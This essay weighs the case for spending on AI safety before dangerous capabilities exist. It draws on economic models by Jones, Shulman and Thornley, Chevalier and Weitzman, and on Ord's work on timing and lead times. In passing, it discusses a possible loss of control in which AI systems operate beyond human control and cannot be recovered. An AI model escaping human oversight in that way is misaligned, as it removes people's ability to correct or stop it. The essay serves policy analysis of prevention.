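# Justifying Spending on AI Safety Before Dangerous Capabilities Exist

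## The decision to spend before the danger is shown

Early safety spending is money, computing power or staff time that an organisation commits to preventing a harm before any system has shown it can cause that harm. In artificial intelligence (AI), it funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, tests for dangerous abilities, and government staff who can judge the results. Whoever approves such a budget relies on trends, forecasts and argument, because there is not yet a demonstrated risk, meaning a danger that a test, an incident or a working system has shown.

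The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected.

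### Lead time

The dilemma exists because funders can't buy most protection on the day a danger appears. The lead time of a preparation is the time between starting it and having protection that works, and it determines the latest useful starting date. If a danger will arrive in year T and the preparation takes L years, work has to begin by year T − L. Suppose a method for testing models takes four years to develop. If the ability it tests for is ten years away, the funder can wait six years without losing anything. If the ability is three years away, the funder is already a year late.

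Estimates of L are rough. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), research programmes take years to mature, building a supply of trained people takes sustained effort, and computing infrastructure is slow to procure and build. The study makes this point about national competitiveness, but safety research needs the same kinds of people and machines. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Ord lists other work that takes years to pay off, such as completing a doctorate, founding an organisation or rising through a government. One of his examples is AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Bengio and colleagues note that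 major laws also typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

If T were known, a funder could count back from it to decide when to start. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He uses the term to mean roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. On his estimate, a five-year programme that starts today has more than a one in ten chance of finishing too late, and a one in ten chance of finishing at least 95 years before anyone needs it. He argues that by the time the uncertainty resolves, only "knee-jerk responses" will still be possible.

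A long lead time can also count against a project. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. They conclude that work should begin immediately, with priority for actions that organisations can carry out quickly. Giving priority to quick actions is easier to defend than starting immediately. If a danger is two years off, a six-year programme cannot protect against its arrival, even if it starts now. The reason to fund such a programme anyway is that the danger may be ten years off.

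### Two ways to be wrong

A funder who moves too late may face the consequences of underpreparation that Sarma and colleagues describe: dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards, safety failures in high-stakes settings, and regulatory chaos. But if the funder moves too early, the danger may never come, and the money is lost along with whatever else it could have paid for, including work on problems that already exist.

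The danger may also arrive in a different form from the one the funder expected. Ord asks what the world would be like if transformative AI arrived in 2035. Other companies might lead the field, the core technology might have changed, and nobody can say who would hold power in Washington. He advises less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to present conditions. Bengio and colleagues give an example from regulation. Some rules decide which models need special risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer, so a threshold based on training may miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

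Several of the harms that Sarma and colleagues attribute to haste come from premature regulation: compliance costs that favour large firms, barriers to openly shared software, and research that nobody starts. A research grant causes none of these directly. It can still tie up scarce researchers for years on the wrong question, but it doesn't restrict anyone else's work. To that extent, early spending is easier to justify than early regulation, and an argument for the first may not be enough to justify the second.

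The two errors also differ in visibility. After a disaster, the failure to prepare is obvious and easy to blame on someone, whereas the costs of overpreparation are diffuse and delayed. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the costs of overpreparation easier to underweight. Before any disaster, the bias could run the other way, because the spending is known while the harm is only forecast. On security, they judge that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be substantially worse than building testing infrastructure too early, though they don't quantify either loss. They also warn that this kind of reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precaution, because someone can always cite a possible catastrophe to defend spending more. Even a funder who is sure that preparing too late is the worse error still has to decide how much to spend.

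### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Insurers face a similar choice when they set money aside for losses that may not happen, but they have records to guide them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is too nearly unique to group with others. An insurer can pool thousands of houses, but there is no comparable sample of worlds in which human-level AI arrived.

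People often omit Knight's qualification that someone deciding a single case will turn an opinion into a rough probability and act on it much as they would on a measured one. Uncertainty in his sense therefore does not prevent a decision, but the decision maker can no longer group cases so that the errors cancel out. He thought an intelligent person would hardly ever regard a case as wholly isolated, and allowed one exception, a decision that put the person's whole fortune or life at stake. The most severe AI scenarios resemble that exception, since later decisions could not make up for the loss.

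Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, needed it for policy questions that stretch decades ahead, and tried out their methods on global sustainable development. It exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the models that describe how the main forces at work relate to one another;
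2. the probabilities of the key variables in those models;
3. the value of the possible outcomes.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current introduction to the field, keeps the same three parts and refers to "experts or stakeholders" who do not know or cannot agree. Disagreement alone is therefore enough to create deep uncertainty. A foundation's director may feel certain of her own probabilities and still face deep uncertainty if her equally well-informed board holds different ones.

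### Which parts of the AI case are deeply uncertain

Timing is the best-documented part of this decision. Sarma and colleagues review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. How a survey frames the question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. These forecasters had no track record on AGI, which had not arrived when they were asked, and an analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

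Individual forecasters also change their estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, shifted his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, but he remained very uncertain. Ord reproduces his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which had a median of 2030 and an 80 per cent interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also compares forecasts from 2023 with later ones. Kokotajlo's dates had moved later, while those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who expects a much slower arrival, had moved earlier.

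People dispute the size of the harm for a different reason. They disagree about how the world works, which is the first item in Lempert's definition. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. A better estimate of a single probability would not reconcile the two groups. The third item in the definition also matters. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently.

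The case for any particular safety grant depends on how much protection the work would provide, but this gets less attention than when dangerous capabilities will arrive. In mature safety-critical industries, products often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. They also find limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that leading developers have adopted voluntarily. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision maker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Funders are paying for that change, so expert agreement on the probability of catastrophe would not establish the value of a particular research programme.

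Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power, the flow of investment and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates as robust signals, and specific arrival dates as weak ones. Some dangers have already been demonstrated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the evidence on cybersecurity as robust. An AI agent in one competition had identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations.

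Other dangers remain forecasts. Bengio and colleagues judged in February that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. Models have become considerably more capable since, but none has permanently escaped human control. The danger from biological weapons is less clear. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help novices make such weapons, and it is still hard to tell how far practical obstacles would stop those novices anyway. An organisation that now pays for defences against AI hacking is responding to a demonstrated risk, while one that pays for protection against irreversible loss of control is still spending early. Organisations will have to decide again whether to spend early for each capability that forecasters expect next.

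### Three policies, three futures

A small numerical example illustrates the choice. Its figures are invented, and nobody has estimated them for AI. A decision maker must choose a policy before learning which of three states will occur. In the first, there is no danger. In the second, a danger arrives late, after a warning that people recognise. In the third, it arrives early and without warning.

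The first policy is to wait, spending nothing until danger appears. The second is to fund a pilot, a small effort that can expand if a warning comes. The third is to fund the full programme now. Each entry in the table is a loss, the money spent plus the harm suffered, measured in the same unit.

| Policy | No danger | Late danger, with warning | Early danger, without warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
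| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Pilot | 2 | 22 | 62 |
| Full programme | 10 | 20 | 40 |

If there is no danger, waiting causes no loss. If the danger comes late, the loss of 40 includes both the rushed response after the warning and the harm that response fails to prevent. If the danger comes early, no protection is in place and the harm is 100.

The pilot costs 2 in every state. If a warning comes, the decision maker spends 10 more to expand it, and harm of 10 remains, for a total of 22. If the danger comes early, there is no time to expand the pilot, and harm of 60 remains.

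The full programme costs 10 in every state. It leaves harm of 0 if there is no danger, 10 if the danger comes late and 30 if it comes early.

The two errors are running a full programme when no danger comes, which wastes 10, and waiting when the danger comes early, which loses 100. The pilot's results depend on lead time. It leaves harm of 10 when there is time to build on the pilot and 60 when there is none.

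The table is much simpler than the real problem. It assumes that the first 2 units of spending prevent 40 units of harm from an early danger and that the next 8 prevent only 30 more, but nobody can yet supply such figures for AI safety work. It also measures money and catastrophe in the same unit, which assumes an answer to the dispute over values. It leaves out some combinations, such as a late danger that gives no warning. Even so, no policy has the lowest loss in every column. Waiting does best if there is no danger and the full programme does best if there is one, and the table gives no probabilities for the three states.

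## The expected-value argument: how much to spend

The most familiar way to choose between the three policies is to supply the missing probabilities and compare averages. Suppose the decision maker thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of no danger, an 8 per cent chance of a late danger and a 2 per cent chance of an early one. The expected loss of a policy is its loss in each state multiplied by the probability of that state, added up over the three states:

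- Wait: 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.2
- Pilot: 0.90 × 2 + 0.08 × 22 + 0.02 × 62 = 4.8
- Full programme: 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 40 = 11.4

The pilot is best by a small margin. The full programme is worst because nine times out of ten it costs 10 units and no danger arises.

Economists who apply this rule to AI need four quantities: the probability p of a catastrophe, the value V of what people would lose in one, the fraction f of the probability that safety spending removes, and the cost C of that spending. The spending is worthwhile if p × f × V is greater than C. To decide how much to spend, the funder keeps adding money until the next dollar would lower the expected loss by only a dollar. A very large V can make up for a small p, so someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still accept the argument. But if the spending doesn't reduce the probability at all, it isn't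 worthwhile however large V is.

### Jones's short calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the most detailed attempt to put numbers on these premises. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes V from American safety regulation, where government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. They estimate this from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

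At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over that period at $5,000 a year. Jones rounds this to 5 per cent of GDP a year. He counts only people alive now.

He compares the result with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent and gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 per cent of GDP. The comparison shows that a society will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size, but he doesn't argue that 4 per cent was the right amount.

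The $100,000 is what a person would pay to remove the risk entirely, which nobody can offer. In slides from August 2025, Jones labels the calculation "incomplete so far" because it leaves out how well the spending works. His model is meant to add that.

### Jones's model

A representative person divides income between consumption and safety spending over a period of T years. At the end of the period there is a single chance of extinction. The person chooses the amount of safety spending, x, that maximises

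u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here y is income, u is the satisfaction that consumption brings, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x on safety. V is the value of future life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending is optimal when one more dollar would reduce satisfaction from consumption by as much as it would raise the expected discounted value of future life.

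Jones rearranges this condition into a formula for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones then uses figures he regards as low, 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 per cent for the risk, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 per cent of GDP.

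For fuller results he needs to specify how the risk falls as spending rises. He uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove. α governs how quickly money removes that fraction. Jones sets α through a quantity that is easier to picture, ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on it. In his baseline the period is ten years, δ₀ is 1 per cent, and φ and ξ are both one half. An entire year's GDP would therefore lower the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

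The table gives the shares that Jones calculates when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Optimal share of GDP each year | Remaining risk of extinction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
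| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective safety work can reduce the amount worth spending. The optimal share of GDP is lower when spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk than when it would remove half, because society gets most of the available protection for less money.

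Jones doesn't know the true values either, so he ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for instance, could be anything from 0 to 2 per cent. Still with no weight on future generations, the optimal share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent and the proportion of runs at zero fell to 13 per cent.

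The best amount to spend is zero in some cases because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Jones's shortcut for finding these cases is to multiply what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP, by ξ and by the number of years. If the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. In the baseline, the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if safety spending is a fifth as effective. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent.

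### A problem with the shares

These shares seem inconsistent with the short calculation. Under the baseline assumptions, people would pay about 60 per cent of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of one year's GDP, more than twice that amount, and eliminates only two-thirds of the removable risk.

The result is the same in dollars. American GDP is about $31 trillion. If spending all of it for a year lowered the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, it would save 850,000 of 340 million Americans on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $8.5 trillion, far less than the amount spent. In Jones's model, the first dollars reduce risk somewhat more than the average dollar does, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

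The cause seems to be a mismatch in units of time. Jones credits the spending with ten years of effect but counts only one year of its cost, because he measures the value of life in years of consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, the factor of ten drops out of his shortcut, the product falls from 3 to about 0.3, and the optimal baseline spending is zero. The simulations are centred on the same values, so most of them would probably fall to zero as well. His finding that at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most scenarios is therefore not very reliable.

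The short calculation avoids this problem and gives a usable test. One per cent of American GDP is about $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. At $10 million a life, spending that much for one year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 11,000. The baseline assumes a smaller reduction, but the baseline is a guess. A smaller budget would also need a smaller reduction to be worthwhile, and the first projects may reduce the risk far more per dollar than later ones. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now". He could well be right even if the percentages in his table are too high.

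### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the standard cost-benefit analysis American agencies already use for roads and pollution, which compares costs and benefits in dollars, is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Some philosophers defend such spending by appealing to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much. If the loss of those future lives outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme costs on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and no democracy would keep such a policy.

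The argument begins with Ord's 2020 estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 per cent chance of at least one such event, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. Here, a global catastrophe means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. On these figures, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

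They then propose a package of measures against all three dangers. It would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect it to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
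2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures at each step. If the package reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, and the calculation uses more typical discount rates and values for a life, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

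This is a better argument than Jones's for spending some money, but most of the $400 billion would go on pandemics, and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. The package could therefore be worth its cost even if the AI part achieved nothing. On the same cautious figures, $10 billion for AI would be worthwhile by itself if it lowered the risk of global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Nobody has measured whether any existing programme does this, though it sounds easy to achieve.

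### How much safety the money buys

Estimates of effectiveness differ widely. At the rate in Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Their estimate covers more dangers than his, which explains some of the difference, but neither figure comes from data. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and call this "a low bar". That is a judgement no experiment would settle.

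Safety spending could even have a negative effect. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If some of them are right, part of a safety budget would raise p. Neither Jones's formula nor the cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's calculation allows for this.

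It is also unclear what counts as safety spending. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI is developed. Jones treats the pace of development as fixed and asks only how much to pay for protection. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner drop that assumption in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They too find that a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large safety spending, but in some of their cases the representative person would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Safety would then mean giving up the technology's benefits, a loss that no research budget includes.

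The best reply to these doubts is that the field is small. Shulman and Thornley expect steeply diminishing returns, partly because protections overlap. In their invented example, an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only a quarter of a point more. If AI safety works the same way, the first billions spent reduce risk much more than the next hundred billion. That supports raising spending from a very low level, but it gives no reason to think that the right amount is a fixed share of GDP.

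### What preventing extinction is worth

Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, agrees that society should invest significantly more, but she questions his value for V. Agencies derive the $10 million figure from risks such as car accidents, which kill people one at a time. To use it for extinction, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

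Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this against asteroids, the one extinction risk for which a government has built a defence. She roughly estimates that the chance of an asteroid killing the American population was about 2.4 in a million each year, and that the American programme halved that chance. Over ten years, this saves around 4,000 American lives on average. She puts the programme's cost at $3 billion, a generous estimate, which implies that the government valued each life at about $0.75 million. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model for a danger ten years away.

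Spending on asteroid defence may be low because people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. But in a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not defend against asteroids. Chevalier suggests that voters may be bad at judging very small probabilities, and so put little pressure on politicians. If so, the low spending is a mistake and is not evidence of what lives are worth. People who care about future generations would also say that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, which would make Jones's value too low.

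Her other explanation, free-riding, is harder to dismiss. A country that deflects an asteroid, or makes AI safe, protects everyone else for free, so each country would rather let another one pay. Safety is still worth as much to the world, but a calculation for one representative person leaves out who will spend the money. Shulman and Thornley make the same observation more hopefully. A project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

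### Disputed probabilities

Jones's 1 per cent is low compared with survey estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Lashkari lists reasons to distrust such answers, including overconfidence and the effect of wording. He also quotes Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complaining that many of the survey's questions are written from the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk.

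Defenders of the argument reply that it doesn't need an accurate probability. For Shulman and Thornley, it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. This is an adequate reply to someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent rather than 5, but not to someone who puts it at one in a million. No programme can remove more risk than there is, so at that probability even eliminating the risk would not justify Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI.

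A funder could also be unwilling to settle on one probability. Lashkari suggests that such a funder could judge each action by the least favourable probabilities that seem reasonable. This caution does not always lead to more spending. Safety work looks more valuable if the funder is pessimistic about the danger, but it looks like a waste if the funder is equally pessimistic about whether the work will succeed.

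### When rare outcomes dominate the average

An expected value can depend almost entirely on the most extreme and least likely outcomes. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved the Dismal Theorem in his work on climate change. It shows that under certain conditions these outcomes make the expected loss infinite, so cost-benefit analysis gives no answer.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives a simplified version. Welfare from consumption c is c^(1−α)/(1−α), with α greater than 1, so it falls without limit as c approaches zero. The probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k. A smaller k means a fatter tail, in which probability falls more slowly as disasters get worse. Expected welfare is finite only if k + 2 − α is greater than zero. This condition holds when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but fails when α = 3.5 and k = 1 because the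 harm grows faster than the probability shrinks.

Weitzman concluded that analysts who leave out the tail have to show that it doesn't matter. Nordhaus, also a climate economist, agrees that extreme outcomes can be very important, but he thinks the theorem's conditions are rarely met. The theorem requires unlimited harm as well as a fat tail. If the harm were unlimited, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also found that the record of past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail.

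His other objection, that the theorem includes no policy, matters more for safety spending. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they make no difference to the choice, however much they add to the expected loss. Suppose the three-policy example also includes a one in a thousand chance of a disaster with a loss of 10,000 units. This raises the expected loss from waiting from 5.2 to 15.2. If neither the pilot nor the full programme can make the disaster less likely or less severe, their expected losses also rise by 10, and the pilot is still best. If the full programme could prevent the disaster entirely, it would be the best choice by a wide margin. The decision would then depend on two numbers that nobody can check, the chance of the disaster and the programme's effect on it.

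Like Shulman and Thornley, Jones avoids infinite losses by giving each life a finite value and counting a limited number of people. The difficulty returns when a funder counts the distant future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that figure, lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Almost any safety grant would pass such a test, so the test can't help a funder choose between grants.

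### Background risk

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes these very large numbers. He argues that reducing the danger to humanity can be less valuable when the danger is greater, because people who survive one catastrophe may soon die in another.

His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries, but with a risk of 0.1 per cent it is worth nearly a thousand. If people can lower the risk only in the present century, cutting it from 20 to 19 per cent is worth a twentieth of a century. Cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent is worth half a century, ten times as much, because humanity can expect a much longer future if it survives.

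*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) recalculates a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity spending. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to remove 1 per cent of the risk of biological extinction. One of their three methods, which assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the total risk from all sources is 20 per cent per century. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century, the biosecurity cost stays at $18 to $50.

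The usual reply is that the present danger is temporary, so helping humanity survive a short period of high risk would save an enormous future. Thorstad accepts the logic. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. He finds the arguments for a short period unconvincing, but he leaves aside the possibility that AI itself would end the danger. Some defenders add that a short period need not be likely. A 10 per cent chance of one would contribute 1.6 centuries to the expected value of the work, compared with a total of a tenth of a century in the simplest model. Most of the expected value would then come from the less likely case, which is the kind of calculation Nordhaus and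 Weitzman were arguing about.

Funders who rely on the value of the far future have to answer Thorstad's objection, but it only slightly weakens arguments that count only people alive today. He says his models would hardly challenge work that is worthwhile for the sake of people alive today alone. Even an extinction risk of 20 per cent per century means only about a 6 per cent chance of extinction in the next thirty years, so someone saved from an AI catastrophe can still expect to live most of a normal lifespan. Jones accounts for other risks in his discount factor, and they barely change his results.

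### Break-even points

When a board can't agree on a probability, it can work out which probabilities would change its decision. In the three-policy example, let p be the total probability of danger, and suppose that a late danger is four times as likely as an early one, as it was at the start of this section. The expected losses are then:

- Wait: 52p
- Pilot: 2 + 28p
- Full programme: 10 + 14p

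Waiting is best if p is below about 8 per cent, the pilot is best if p is between about 8 and 57 per cent, and the full programme is best above that. Two board members who put p at 10 and 50 per cent should therefore both vote for the pilot, even though their estimates differ by a factor of five.

The break-even points depend on when the dangers arrive. The pilot would be best at probabilities between 5 and about 27 per cent if every danger came early, and between 10 and 80 per cent if every danger came late. A board that expects little warning should therefore move to the full programme at a much lower probability.

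The pilot's lead is less secure when its effectiveness is uncertain. At the original probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, it costs 2 and lowers the expected loss by 2.4. If it were a fifth less effective than the table assumes, it would lower the expected loss by only 1.92, and waiting would be better.

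## When safety work is worth most

An expected-value calculation can show that $10 billion of safety work is worth its cost without showing whether to spend the money this year or in ten years. Timing matters because an hour of work can achieve far more at some times than at others.

### Five effects of timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described five ways the timing of work affects its value. Only one, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how to prevent it. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then find that she could have chosen better by waiting, because AI was not the most serious risk, a different part of the AI problem mattered more, ordinary AI researchers would have done the work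 anyway, or she should have worked on regulation.

Later events support Ord to some extent. In March 2026, he pointed out that neither large language models nor the transformer design behind them existed nine years earlier. Nobody choosing a research topic in 2014 could have decided to study them.

The other four effects favour early work. Course setting means checking whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. If a movement trains specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on several, it adds more of the wrong specialists each year until someone notices. Self-improvement is also more useful early. A student who takes a degree at the start of a career has longer to use it than one who takes it near the end, and an organisation has longer to benefit from becoming more efficient, or less likely to collapse, if it does so while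 it is young.

Growth is work that produces more work later. Ord's simplest example is investment, where a return of a few per cent a year lets a funder buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can do better. He thought an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although growth levels off once the people easiest to persuade have joined. A movement that grows too quickly may also lose its values or fall apart.

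Ord was least certain about serial depth, or how much of the work people have to do in sequence. Builders can't start the tenth floor until they have built the ninth, however many builders there are. If safety depends on a long series of discoveries, a large budget in the final years can't make up for a late start. But the business examples Ord knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't tell whether that advantage outweighed the danger of working on the wrong problem.

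Overall, he estimated that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. Both figures are guesses. He therefore recommended putting more emphasis on direction, skills and growth for a decade, then doing more research on particular risks in the decades after that. He allowed some early research, for example to find out whether a risk was credible or to make the subject respectable among academics, but its main value would still be its effect on the later effort.

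That decade ended in 2024. When Ord wrote, a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, 12 years away. By his reasoning, nearsightedness is now a weaker objection to specific research than it was in 2014, and that research should get a larger share of the money.

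### Planning for several arrival dates

Ord's range of possible dates is so wide that a funder has no obvious year in which to switch from recruiting and training people to paying for specialist research. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends a portfolio in which some projects produce results soon and others take five years or more.

Ord uses a book to illustrate how much expected value a slow project loses because transformative AI might arrive first. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and be read widely enough to have a real impact. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. If the book would be useless after that, it keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. A project that was twice as valuable as any quicker alternative before this reduction is still the best choice. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to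 ten years to have an impact should stay with it about half the time.

He also favors doing direct work now because fewer people work on AI safety and governance today than probably will later, so each additional person can achieve more. This reason was not among the five effects he described in 2014. He thinks it sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late.

He thinks governments should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He is less sure that people who already work on AI risk should do the same, since many of them may be betting on an early date. He also warns against planning for a single date, using Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast divided into American presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28 per cent chance that AI will match top human experts during the current term,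 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after and 24 per cent later. A plan that suited only the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

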